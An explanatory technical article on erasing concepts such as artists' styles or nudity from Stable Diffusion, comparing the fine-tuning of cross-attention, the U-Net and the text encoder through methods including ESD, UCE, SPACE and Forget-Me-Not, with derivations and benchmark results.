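# Which part of a diffusion model to fine-tune when erasing a concept

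## What are the parts of a text-to-image diffusion model, and how is a concept erased from them?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a machine-learning system that turns a written description into a picture. It starts with random noise and, guided by the description, removes some of that noise at each of several dozen steps until an image remains. Most research on concept erasure uses Stable Diffusion, largely because anyone can download its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers in Munich released the model in 2022 with the companies Runway and Stability AI.

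The training images came from the open web, so the model can also imitate a living painter, draw somebody else's cartoon character, or produce unrequested nudity. Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it stops producing one such thing, called the target concept. The model should still produce everything else as well as before, which is called preservation.

One older remedy is to filter finished images, but the filter is ordinary code, and a user who runs the model at home can delete it. Another is to remove the offending pictures from the training data and train again from scratch, which took 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). The paper compared versions 1.4 and 2.0 on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to yield inappropriate images although many contain no explicit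 words. The retrained version 2.0 still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, against 796 for version 1.4. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a finished model, takes far less computation. The method in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) needed about five minutes per concept.

Fine-tuning can update one chosen group of weights, called a component, and freeze the rest. Following one prompt through Stable Diffusion 1.4 helps show what each candidate component does.

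### One prompt, from text to pixels

A tokenizer splits a prompt such as "painting of olive trees in the style of Van Gogh" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary of 49,408 entries. It adds a start marker and an end marker and pads the list to 77 places. Each number then selects one row, a vector of 768 numbers, from a table of token embeddings. At this stage the vector for "van" is the same whether the prompt is about a painter or a delivery vehicle.

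The text encoder resolves that ambiguity. In Stable Diffusion 1.x it is the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Its twelve layers add information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, so the vector for "gogh" depends on the "van" before it. The output is a sequence of 77 vectors, again with 768 numbers each. Stable Diffusion's developers kept the pretrained CLIP encoder's weights frozen while they trained the rest.

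The image starts as noise on a small grid. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of saving computation. An autoencoder learns to compress and restore images, and the diffusion process runs on the compressed version, called the latent. Stable Diffusion 1.4 compresses a 512 by 512 image with three color values per pixel to a 64 by 64 grid with four values per cell, reducing 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

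The denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks that grid in stages and then enlarges it again. Sixteen of its layers take in the prompt, with six on the way down, one at the bottleneck and nine on the way up (*Unsupervised Semantic Correspondence Using Stable Diffusion*, 2023). At every step the U-Net receives the noisy latent, the step number and the 77 text vectors, and it predicts the noise in the latent. A sampling rule then subtracts part of the predicted noise. After about fifty steps, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the latent into pixels. The decoder never receives the text, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) has no category for erasure methods that edit the decoder.

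The parts differ greatly in size.

| Part of Stable Diffusion 1.x | Parameters | What it works on |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 123 million | the prompt's tokens |
| Denoiser (U-Net) | 860 million | the latent, the step number, the text vectors |
| Cross-attention layers, within the U-Net | about 44 million | image features and text vectors |
| Key and value projections, within cross-attention | about 19 million | text vectors only |
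| Autoencoder | 84 million | images and latents |

The totals for the main parts come from *Align your Latents* (2023). For version 1.5, which has the same design, *LightFair* (2025) gives exact counts of 123,060,480 parameters in the text encoder and 859,520,964 in the U-Net. The token-embedding table accounts for about 38 million of the text encoder's parameters. In *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) put cross-attention at 5% of the weights and its key and value projections at 3%. The 3% looks generously rounded. The file they store for each new concept takes 75 MB, which at four bytes per weight is about 19 million weights, or a little over 2% of the U-Net.

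### Cross-attention and self-attention

Cross-attention is the only place where the prompt's vectors enter the denoiser. Rombach and colleagues write the operation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V = W_V\,\tau(y).$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ stands for the image features inside the U-Net at step $t$, $\tau(y)$ for the text vectors of prompt $y$, and $d$ for the length of a query or key vector. Each layer has its own three trainable weight matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ acts on the image features, while the key matrix $W_K$ and the value matrix $W_V$ act only on the text vectors. The formula omits a further matrix that maps the result back into the image features.

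A layer that works at the full 64 by 64 resolution has 4,096 image positions and 77 tokens. The product $QK^{T}$ is a table with 4,096 rows and 77 columns, and each cell holds a score for how well one position matches one token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by $V$ gives each position a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. Each column of the weight table, laid out as a 64 by 64 picture, is one token's attention map. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) writes the weight of token $j$'s value at pixel $i$ as $M_{ij}$.

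Editing $W_K$ therefore changes where a word influences the image, and editing $W_V$ changes what the word contributes there.

Self-attention uses the same formula with the image features in all three roles. The table becomes 4,096 by 4,096, and each position gathers information from the other positions in the picture, which helps distant parts of an object fit together. It uses no text vectors, although the image features already carry traces of the prompt from earlier layers. Gandikota and colleagues compare two similar images of cars, one generated from a prompt containing the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt included the word, while self-attention contributed in both cases.

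That contrast is why we would expect the choice of component to matter. Weights that act on the word "car" should be a good place to break the link between the word and the object, but other parts of the network may still be able to draw cars. For their customization method, Kumari and colleagues studied which weights change most when a model learns a new concept. They fine-tuned the entire U-Net on pictures of a moongate, a circular garden gate, and measured how far each layer's weights moved relative to their original size. The cross-attention weights moved considerably more than the others. However, the layers that change most when a model learns a concept may not be the right ones to change when erasing it.

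Newer models such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 have no separate cross-attention layers because they process text and image tokens together in joint attention.

### Classifier-free guidance

A denoiser that simply follows its prompt tends to follow it loosely. Classifier-free guidance is the standard correction, and erasure methods build on it. At each step the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. Write $\epsilon(x_t,c,t)$ for the conditional prediction, with prompt $c$, and $\epsilon(x_t,t)$ for the unconditional one, where $x_t$ is the noisy latent. The sampler then uses

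$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t,t) + \alpha\,\big(\epsilon(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon(x_t,t)\big).$$

The difference in parentheses is the direction in which the prompt shifts the image, and a guidance scale $\alpha$ above 1, commonly 7.5, amplifies it. The model can make unconditional predictions because CompVis, the Munich group behind Stable Diffusion, dropped the text from 10% of the examples when it trained version 1.4.

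### The negative-guidance objective

Gandikota and colleagues turned this arithmetic around to make a training target. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), starts from a statement about probabilities. Let $P^{*}$ be the distribution of images from the original, frozen model and $P$ the distribution wanted from the edited one. Images that look like concept $c$ should become less likely, to a degree that a strength parameter $\eta$ sets:

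$$P(x) \propto \frac{P^{*}(x)}{P^{*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the quotient into a difference, $\log P^{*}(x) - \eta \log P^{*}(c\mid x)$, plus a constant. Bayes' rule gives $\log P^{*}(c\mid x) = \log P^{*}(x\mid c) + \log P^{*}(c) - \log P^{*}(x)$. The term $\log P^{*}(c)$ does not depend on the image, so it vanishes from the gradient with respect to $x$:

$$\nabla \log P(x) = \nabla \log P^{*}(x) - \eta\,\big(\nabla \log P^{*}(x\mid c) - \nabla \log P^{*}(x)\big).$$

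A diffusion model's noise prediction is an estimate of such a gradient, multiplied by a negative factor that depends only on the step. Every term carries the same factor, so it cancels, and noise predictions can replace the gradients:

$$\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,c,t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^{*}}(x_t,t) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta^{*}}(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^{*}}(x_t,t)\big).$$

The left side is the edited model's prediction for the target prompt, with weights $\theta$, and the right side is computed entirely with the frozen weights $\theta^{*}$. The derivation concerns the model's whole output distribution, but the training rule adjusts only the prediction for prompts that name the concept. This restriction is a choice and does not follow from the algebra. How far the change spreads to other prompts depends on which weights are fine-tuned.

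Training requires no outside images. The edited model generates a partly denoised latent from the concept's name, the frozen model makes its two predictions for that latent, and the optimizer adjusts the chosen component to bring the edited model's prediction closer to a target that combines them. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times, one latent at a time. They call the method ESD-x when the component is the cross-attention layers and ESD-u when it is the rest of the U-Net.

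One of the 16,384 numbers in a prediction is enough to illustrate what $\eta$ does. Suppose the frozen model predicts 0.20 for that number with an empty prompt and 0.50 with "Van Gogh", so the concept raises the prediction by 0.30. The last column assumes that training reaches its target exactly and does not change the unconditional prediction.

| Setting | Prediction for "Van Gogh" | After guidance at 7.5 |
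|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 2.45 |
| $\eta = 0$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $\eta = 1$ | −0.10 | −2.05 |
| $\eta = 3$ | −0.70 | −6.55 |
| $\eta = 10$ | −2.80 | −22.30 |

With $\eta = 0$, the concept's name has no effect. With $\eta = 1$, the prediction is as far from the unconditional value as it was before erasure, but in the opposite direction. Guidance then multiplies this difference by $\alpha$, so the total push away from the concept is $\alpha\eta$ times the original difference. Large values of $\eta$ therefore require predictions far outside the range of the denoiser's training, so collateral damage is unsurprising. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity with ESD-u, raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss of classification accuracy on unrelated objects from 7% to 34%.

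The table's assumption holds only approximately in real training. The empty prompt is encoded as 77 vectors, for a start marker and padding, and these also pass through cross-attention. An edit to any component can therefore shift the unconditional prediction too.

Negative guidance pushes the model away from a concept without specifying a replacement, whereas the usual alternative trains it toward one. In the ablation method of Kumari and colleagues, the user picks a broader concept as an anchor, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat, and fine-tuning minimizes the distance between the model's predictions for "a cute little Grumpy Cat" and "a cute little cat". In the example above, an anchor prediction of 0.25 would make 0.25 the target. This method has no strength parameter that could be set too high and cause overshooting, but the result depends on choosing a sensible anchor.

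### How researchers score an erasure

The measures in common use are these.

| Measure | What it computes | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure accuracy | share of images, from prompts naming the target concept, in which a classifier still finds it | low |
| Accuracy on other concepts | the same classifier's accuracy on prompts for concepts that should survive | high |
| FID | distance between two sets of images in the feature space of an image classifier | low |
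| CLIP score | similarity between an image and its prompt, according to CLIP | high |
| LPIPS | perceptual distance between two images, here before and after the edit | high for the target concept, low for others |
| Attack success rate | share of adversarial prompts, inputs chosen to revive the concept, that succeed | low |

Kim and Qi define an "erasure success rate" as the share of images in which the classifier still detects the concept, so despite the name, a lower rate means a more successful erasure. UnlearnCanvas, a 2024 benchmark that pairs each of 60 painting styles with each of 20 kinds of object, instead reports unlearning accuracy, the share of images in which the classifier no longer recognizes the target, so higher is better. It also measures preservation with two scores. After a style is erased, in-domain retain accuracy tests the remaining styles, and cross-domain retain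 accuracy tests the objects.

Measuring erasure with a classifier also requires its score on the unedited model's images. Gandikota and colleagues found that a classifier recognized the original model's cassette players only 15.6% of the time, so that score had little room to fall. A lower score can also reflect the loss of one distinctive detail, as when their edits removed the crosses from churches but kept the buildings. Erasure of a style is harder to measure because people themselves distinguish artists' styles only loosely. When they asked thirteen people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that an image came from a given artist, genuine works averaged 3.85, works by similar human artists 3.16 and the unedited model's imitations 3.21.

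Researchers usually use a detector, NudeNet, to check generated images for nudity. Gandikota and colleagues noticed many false positives for one of its anatomical classes and checked those images by hand.

Accuracy on other concepts depends on which concepts the tester picks. An edit that removes Van Gogh can leave golf balls intact but distort other Impressionists, which Kim and Qi consider an under-studied kind of damage. For this reason, Kumari and colleagues' ablation study tests close neighbors, such as other cat breeds after removing Grumpy Cat. UnlearnCanvas covers many styles and objects, but it uses a version of Stable Diffusion first fine-tuned on the benchmark's own images, so its scores are for that altered model. Its prompts also name the style and the object, so the scores don't cover prompts that only hint at them.

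FID summarizes each set of images by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its features and computes

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

In erasure research the reference set is usually COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, so FID barely reflects damage to concepts that are rare in COCO. It can even improve, as when Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity and FID went from 14.50 to 13.68. They suggest that this is because COCO contains no nudity. FID values are also hard to compare between papers. Safe Latent Diffusion, a method that steers generation away from unsafe content without changing the model's weights, had a published FID of 18.76 in its strongest setting, but Gandikota and colleagues obtained 25.29 when they ran it.

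CLIP scores differ little between the candidates. On the same COCO prompts, the original model scored 0.1592, the edited and guided versions scored between 0.1583 and 0.1594, and real photographs scored lowest, at 0.1561. A large drop would signal a problem, but a stable score is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

LPIPS measures how much an image differs from the original but doesn't show what changed, so an image can have a high LPIPS score and still keep the painter's brushwork.

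The attack success rate measures only how often the tested attack works. Some attacks optimize a prompt with full access to the denoiser, and others work through the text encoder or a substitute model. A low rate against one attack doesn't show that the others would fail, or that the same attack would fail if it ran longer.

### The difficulty with most comparisons

Published tables often compare methods that edit the text encoder, cross-attention or the whole U-Net. These methods usually differ in their training objectives too, so their ranking is not a reliable ranking of components. For example, AdvUnlearn fine-tunes the text encoder, but according to Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, its loss also combines ESD's with a second term that holds predictions for other prompts in place. It also trains against adversarial prompts. If AdvUnlearn beats ESD,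 the reason could be the text encoder, the extra term or the adversarial training.

Some erasure objectives partly determine which component to fine-tune. Some methods calculate new weights in one step instead of training gradually. They minimize $\lVert Wc_{\text{erase}} - W_0c_{\text{replace}}\rVert^2$, where $W_0$ is an original weight matrix, $W$ is its replacement, and the two $c$ vectors encode the target concept and its substitute. Within the denoiser, this approach suits the key and value projections because they multiply the text vectors directly. Similarly, a loss on attention maps requires layers that attend to the prompt.

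Few studies keep the training objective fixed and vary which component is fine-tuned. Gandikota and colleagues compare ESD-x with ESD-u. In their study of concept ablation, Kumari and colleagues compare fine-tuning the key and value projections, the text embedding and the full U-Net. *Forget-Me-Not* (2023) compares fine-tuning cross-attention with fine-tuning the full U-Net.

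## What does changing only the cross-attention layers achieve?

Editing only the cross-attention layers mainly changes how a model responds to particular words. It can remove an artist's style from images whose prompts name the artist, while leaving images from most other prompts nearly unchanged. It also damages concepts whose text vectors resemble the target's, and this damage grows as developers erase more concepts.

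### Why the edit follows the words

The key and value matrices take only the prompt's 77 text vectors as input. If an edit changes one of these matrices from $W_0$ to $W$, its output for a text vector $x$ changes by $(W-W_0)x$. If that change is small for every vector in a prompt, the keys and values stay nearly the same, and the denoiser, whose other weights are frozen, produces nearly the same image.

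How small it is depends on the edit, and the simplest case gives an exact answer. TIME is a method for changing a model's default assumptions, such as that roses are red, and *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) builds on it. To make a text vector $c$ behave like another vector $c_*$, TIME minimizes

$$\lVert Wc - W_0c_*\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert_F^2.$$

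The second term adds up the squared changes to all the weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily they count. For a single concept, solving for $W$ gives

$$(W-W_0)\,x = \frac{c^{T}x}{\lambda+\lVert c\rVert^2}\;W_0(c_*-c).$$

Every text vector moves in the same direction, away from the old concept and toward its substitute, and the dot product $c^{T}x$ determines how far. A vector at right angles to $c$ does not move, one that partly overlaps with $c$ moves part of the way, and $c$ moves almost the whole way if $\lambda$ is small. The edit therefore acts on a direction in the space of text vectors, and it can target particular words only because different words usually have different vectors.

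*TRACE* (2025) states an idealized version of this as a theorem. If every cross-attention layer gives a word the keys and values of a substitute word, then a prompt containing the word produces exactly the images the unedited model would produce with the substitute in its place. This requires the prompt's other vectors to be the same in both cases, but in Stable Diffusion 1.x they differ because CLIP passes information from each token to all later ones. The vectors for the end marker, the padding and any words after "Gogh" all contain some information about the painter.

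That overlap also lets an edit affect words it did not target. Gandikota and colleagues tested this with ESD-x, which trains the cross-attention layers using negative guidance. They used it to erase five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, including "Parisian Iron Lady" and "Famous Tower in Paris", then generated 100 images from prompts that used the tower's ordinary name. The original model drew the tower in 79 of them and the edited models in 38 on average. Synonyms' vectors overlap enough for the erasure to spread, but in this test it removed the tower from only about half the images that would have shown it. ESD-x is even less effective when a prompt only implies the concept, as the I2P prompts do with nudity.

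ESD-x also trains the query matrices, which act on image features, so it changes more than how the layers process text. But the output of a cross-attention layer is still a weighted average of the prompt's value vectors, so the edited layer has little of the concept to suppress when the prompt does not contain it.

### ESD-x on artists' styles

Artists' styles suit this kind of edit because users usually request a style by name. Gandikota and colleagues erased the styles of four contemporary artists (Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng) and of the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*, one at a time. The thirteen people who had rated the unedited model's imitations from 1 to 5 also rated images that the edited models made from generic prompts such as "Art by [artist]". Each image appeared beside five genuine works by the artist, and each person gave an average of about 170 ratings.

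For comparison, the researchers also steered the unedited model with Safe Latent Diffusion, using the artist's name as the concept to avoid. Separately, they steered it with a negative prompt, a common technique in which the user lists what the image should not contain.

| Method | Rating for the erased style | Rating for a style that was not the target |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion | 3.21 ± 0.15 | not applicable |
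| ESD-x | 1.12 ± 0.06 | 2.92 ± 0.18 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 ± 0.14 | 2.50 ± 0.16 |
| Negative prompt | 2.22 ± 0.16 | 2.44 ± 0.15 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. ESD-x brought the erased style's score almost to the bottom of the scale and kept the other styles closer to the unedited model's 3.21 than either alternative did, though their score still fell by about 0.3 points. Every prompt in the study named an artist, and an edit tied to particular words should do best on such prompts. The study also compared editing weights with steering the sampler, so it does not show whether cross-attention was the best component to train.

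A second measurement used LPIPS across ten artists, including Van Gogh, Picasso and Rembrandt. The distance was between 0.31 and 0.47 for the erased style and between 0.15 and 0.26 for other styles. The gap was widest for *Ajin* (0.46 against 0.15) and narrowest for Caravaggio (0.31 against 0.21). The averages were 0.375 and 0.211, so styles that should have stayed the same changed more than half as much as the target did, though some of that change may be harmless.

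When erasing a style, the choice of layers affects how much other styles change. With the same objective, fine-tuning only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) to erase Van Gogh limited most of the change to prompts with his name, while fine-tuning the other U-Net layers (ESD-u) also removed aspects of his style from many other artists' images.

### Unified Concept Editing

ESD-x reaches its new weights through 1,000 steps of training. Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, calculates them directly. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues edit only the key and value matrices, and the developer supplies two lists of concepts. For each concept $c_i$ in the erase list $E$, the developer chooses a target output $v_i^*$. For each concept $c_j$ in the preserve list $P$, the output should stay what it was. The new matrix minimizes

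$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j - W_0c_j\rVert^2.$$

The first sum is the erase term and the second is the preserve term. To erase a style, the method sets the target to $v_i^* = W_0c_*$, where $c_*$ is the vector for a broader word, so that "Kelly McKernan" produces the keys and values of "art". For nudity, $c_*$ is the vector for an empty prompt. If a name has several tokens, the method aligns its last token with the last token of the substitute.

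The objective is quadratic in $W$, so it has a single lowest point wherever the vectors in the two lists are varied enough. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W\Big(\sum_{E} c_ic_i^{T} + \sum_{P} c_jc_j^{T}\Big) = \sum_{E} v_i^*c_i^{T} + \sum_{P} W_0c_jc_j^{T},$$

and multiplying both sides by the inverse of the matrix in parentheses gives the answer:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^*c_i^{T} + \sum_{P} W_0c_jc_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_ic_i^{T} + \sum_{P} c_jc_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}.$$

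That inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole text space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.x, so a short list is not enough. The researchers therefore add one artificial preserve term for each of the 768 coordinate directions. With only these terms in the preserve list, suitably scaled, UCE becomes TIME, which resists all changes equally. Adding real preserve concepts lets UCE resist changes to those concepts in particular.

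The calculation takes less than a minute. It needs only the concepts' text vectors, with no generated images and no backpropagation through the denoiser (*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, 2026).

### A two-dimensional example

Shrinking the text vectors from 768 numbers to two makes the side effects visible. Let the old matrix be the identity, so that every vector initially produces itself. The concept to erase is $(1,0)$, its substitute is $(0,1)$, and the preserve list contains only $(0,1)$. The two listed vectors already span the plane, so the example needs no artificial terms. The matrix to invert is the identity again, and the formula gives

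$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both demands hold exactly, since $(1,0)$ now gives $(0,1)$ and $(0,1)$ still gives itself. Now take $(0.6,0.8)$, a neighbor that appears in neither list and might be another painter who shares some of the target's vocabulary. The new matrix sends it to $(0,1.4)$, moving its entire component along the erased concept onto the substitute. A vector that overlaps less with the erased concept changes much less. For example, $(0.1,0.995)$ becomes $(0,1.095)$.

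Adding the neighbor to the preserve list changes the result to

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.18&0.24\\0.82&0.76\end{pmatrix}.$$

The neighbor now maps to $(0.30,1.10)$, which halves its displacement. But the erased concept maps to $(0.18,0.82)$, keeping 18% of its old output, and the original preserve concept moves to $(0.24,0.76)$. A two-dimensional map cannot satisfy all three constraints exactly, so the least-squares solution spreads the error among them.

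A real text space has far more dimensions. As long as the listed vectors are linearly independent, some matrix maps each of them exactly to its target, so a long preserve list can protect many neighbors without weakening the erasure much. The artificial terms make the fit somewhat less exact, and this freedom runs out as the lists approach 768 entries, the number of dimensions. How much an unlisted neighbor changes still depends on its overlap with the listed concepts.

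### How many concepts an edit can erase

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and put the rest in the preserve list. They then scored the model on COCO captions. The CLIP scores here use a larger scale than those quoted earlier for ESD.

| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | LPIPS from the original | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unedited model) | – | 31.32 | – | 14.49 |
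| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 0.05 | 14.37 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 0.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 0.30 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 0.44 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 0.47 | 85.48 |

The edit holds up to about 100 erased artists and then fails badly. Everyday captions rarely name a painter, so the collapse at 500 shows that the damage is not always limited to prompts that name an erased artist. One explanation is that hundreds of erased vectors cover so many directions in the text space that ordinary words overlap with some of them. The researchers suggest instead that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because each additional erased artist is also one fewer preserved artist.

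In a second experiment, the researchers erased ten artists, varied only the number of artists on the preserve list, and measured LPIPS on 100 artists who were in neither list. Interference almost disappeared once the preserve list reached 500. That is a long list for erasing ten styles, although names are easy to collect.

For objects, early results were better than the example would predict. The same researchers erased one of ten ImageNet classes at a time, without choosing any concepts to preserve. A classifier's average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on the erased class but was 79.8% on the other nine, slightly above the unedited model's 78.2%. Bui (2025), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, got a much worse result with the same ten classes when he marked five for erasure and five for preservation. UCE erased its targets completely, but accuracy on the remaining five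 fell from 78.0% to 23.4%. When he gave UCE the names of the classes he would test, accuracy recovered to 62.1%, with a spread of 34.6 points either way. Erasing five classes instead of one probably explains part of the gap between the studies. Bui concludes that UCE depends strongly on its preserve set, and a developer who does not know what users will ask for cannot write the ideal list.

The objective matters as well as the choice of layers. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased nudity with both UCE and ESD-x and compared the edited models' COCO images with the original model's. LPIPS was 0.12 for UCE and 0.18 for ESD-x, and the CLIP scores were 31.26 and 30.81. Both methods edit only cross-attention layers, so the choice of layers cannot explain the difference. UCE leaves the query matrices alone, but unlike ESD-x it also has an explicit target for the erased concept and terms that hold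 other outputs in place.

### Sparse projections for larger models

On Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor to version 1.5, closed-form editing has the opposite problem and often erases the concept too weakly. Novello and Tonello (2026) report in *Empty Space* that the key and value matrices grow from 19 million weights in version 1.5 to 340 million in SDXL. They argue that UCE therefore spreads many tiny changes across each entire matrix and leaves much of the concept in place.

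Their method, SPACE, adds one term to a UCE objective that already includes TIME's penalty on change:

$$\lambda\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|,$$

the sum of the absolute values of all the entries in the new matrix. This penalty drives small weights to exactly zero. It also rules out a one-step solution, because an absolute value has no derivative at zero, so SPACE repeats two operations. It takes a gradient step on the rest of the objective, then moves every weight a fixed distance toward zero and stops at zero any weight that would cross it. With a momentum term that speeds up convergence, 1,000 iterations on SDXL take less than two minutes on one consumer graphics card.

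SPACE penalizes the finished matrix $W$ rather than the change $W-W_0$, so the finished matrix is sparse. The method sets 80% to 90% of the weights to zero, including weights that served other concepts, which shrinks the file of edited weights from 630 MB to 188 MB. There is little reason to expect such an edit to spare neighboring concepts, and the paper's own figures support this. Novello and Tonello erased Van Gogh from SDXL by mapping the name to "art", then measured how often CLIP still recognized each requested style.

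| Requested style | Unedited SDXL | UCE | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (erased) | 100 | 86 | 72 |
| Monet | 100 | 94 | 88 |
| Picasso | 100 | 98 | 58 |
| Watercolor | 100 | 98 | 92 |
| Hokusai | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Warhol | 98 | 96 | 74 |

SPACE removed more of Van Gogh's style than UCE did, but it damaged Picasso's style even more than Van Gogh's. The side effects are also hard to predict, since recognition of Picasso was 92% when the researchers erased Monet along with Van Gogh. SPACE does better when the list of erased artists is long. As the researchers erased more artists, UCE's scores eventually fell for both erased and preserved styles, while SPACE held up much better, with a sparsity penalty that the researchers adjusted as the list grew.

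Control experiments tie SPACE's stronger erasure to sparsity. With $\lambda=0$, the same 1,000 iterations produced images close to UCE's, so repetition alone does not explain the gain. Increasing the weight on UCE's erase term did not help either, and gradually destroyed the match between image and prompt. SPACE reaches its final sparsity early, but stopping there gives poor scores on the concepts in the preserve list. The later iterations rebuild those concepts in the remaining weights.

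On SDXL, a detector found nudity in 61 images before editing, 37 after UCE and 16 after SPACE. The comparison is not quite even, because SPACE mapped "nude woman" to "woman with clothes", while UCE used the general target "nudity". Novello and Tonello say UCE did worse with the more specific wording. On Juggernaut-XL, a popular variant of SDXL, a stronger penalty cut the count from 48 images to 19, but the Kernel Inception Distance (a relative of FID) between the edited and original models' images on unrelated prompts rose from 0.004 to 0.011. SPACE also resists adversarial prompts better than UCE, at least on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

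### Protecting the neighbors

Fine-grained categories are the hardest test of whether erasing one concept damages others, because two dog breeds have far more in common than a dog and a truck. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) erased ten breeds at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used a classifier to check both the erased breeds and the rest. The methods they compared included MACE, which trains a small adapter for each concept and then, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), fuses the adapters in closed form.

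| Method | Accuracy on the ten erased breeds | Accuracy on other breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100 | 100 |
| ESD-x | 24.8 | 35.6 |
| UCE | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| MACE | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Neighbor-aware method | 26.8 | 91.9 |

UCE and MACE erased the ten breeds along with nearly all the others. ESD-x also lost most of the other breeds, so the damage is not limited to closed-form solutions. Even erasing only the Bluetick, a hunting dog, reduced accuracy on the remaining breeds to 56.7% for UCE and 67.1% for ESD-x.

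The neighbor-aware method in the last row replaces a hand-written preserve list with an automatic search. It compares the target's text vector with a large pool of phrases, such as the titles of Wikipedia articles, and keeps the most similar ones. It discards abstract or obscure entries and ranks the rest by visual similarity to the target. The method then works in three stages:

1. It weakens the part of the key and value matrices' input that lies along the target's directions, and puts back a share of what overlaps with the neighbors' directions. In the two-dimensional example, this would return some of the neighbor's lost 0.6.
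2. At each sampling step it runs the U-Net once to find image positions that still attend to the target, and reduces their attention to it in a second run.
3. Where the signal is still strong, it sets the image features to zero.

The first stage refines the cross-attention edits above, but the other two operate on the image as it forms. The 91.9% is the result of all three stages together, so it isn't evidence for changing cross-attention alone. The method also leaves more of the target behind than UCE does, with 26.8% accuracy on the erased breeds. It checks each prompt for the target and applies the matching correction during generation, so someone who runs the model on their own computer could leave the correction out. UCE and ESD-x change the weights themselves, which makes the erasure harder to remove but means its side effects apply to every prompt.

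## How does suppressing a concept's attention maps work?

ESD-x and UCE both train the model to produce something else when given the target's name. *Forget-Me-Not* instead trains the same cross-attention layers to stop image positions from attending to the name at all. The method is quick and needs no substitute concept. In an independent test, however, it left most objects recognizable, probably in part because other tokens in the prompt also carry information about the concept.

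### The training loop

The user supplies a few pictures of the concept, real or generated, and a prompt that names it. Training then repeats five steps:

1. Encode the prompt and note which positions hold the concept's tokens. In "a photo of Van Gogh", these are the fifth and sixth of the 77 places, counting the start marker.
2. Pick a reference picture and a noise level at random, and blend the picture with that much noise.
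3. Run the U-Net once on the noisy picture with the prompt, and record the attention maps in every cross-attention layer.
4. Square each weight in the concept's columns and add up the squares.
5. Adjust the trainable weights to make that sum smaller.

The sum in step 4 is the whole loss. If $M^{(l)}_{ij}$ is the weight that image position $i$ gives to token $j$ in layer $l$, and $N$ is the set of the concept's token positions, then

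$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in N}\big(M^{(l)}_{ij}\big)^2.$$

ESD and concept ablation train the U-Net's noise prediction toward a target. Forget-Me-Not does not use the noise prediction, so it has no such target, and it also has no term that protects other concepts. It therefore has to limit the damage by changing few weights for a short time. Some concepts need as few as 35 steps, or about 30 seconds. The published algorithm repeats until the model has forgotten the concept, so the user has to judge when to stop.

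A layer's attention map depends on its query and key matrices but not its value matrix. Value matrices affect the loss only by changing the image features that later layers turn into queries. Training therefore mostly changes where a word influences the image, and changes what the word contributes only as a side effect.

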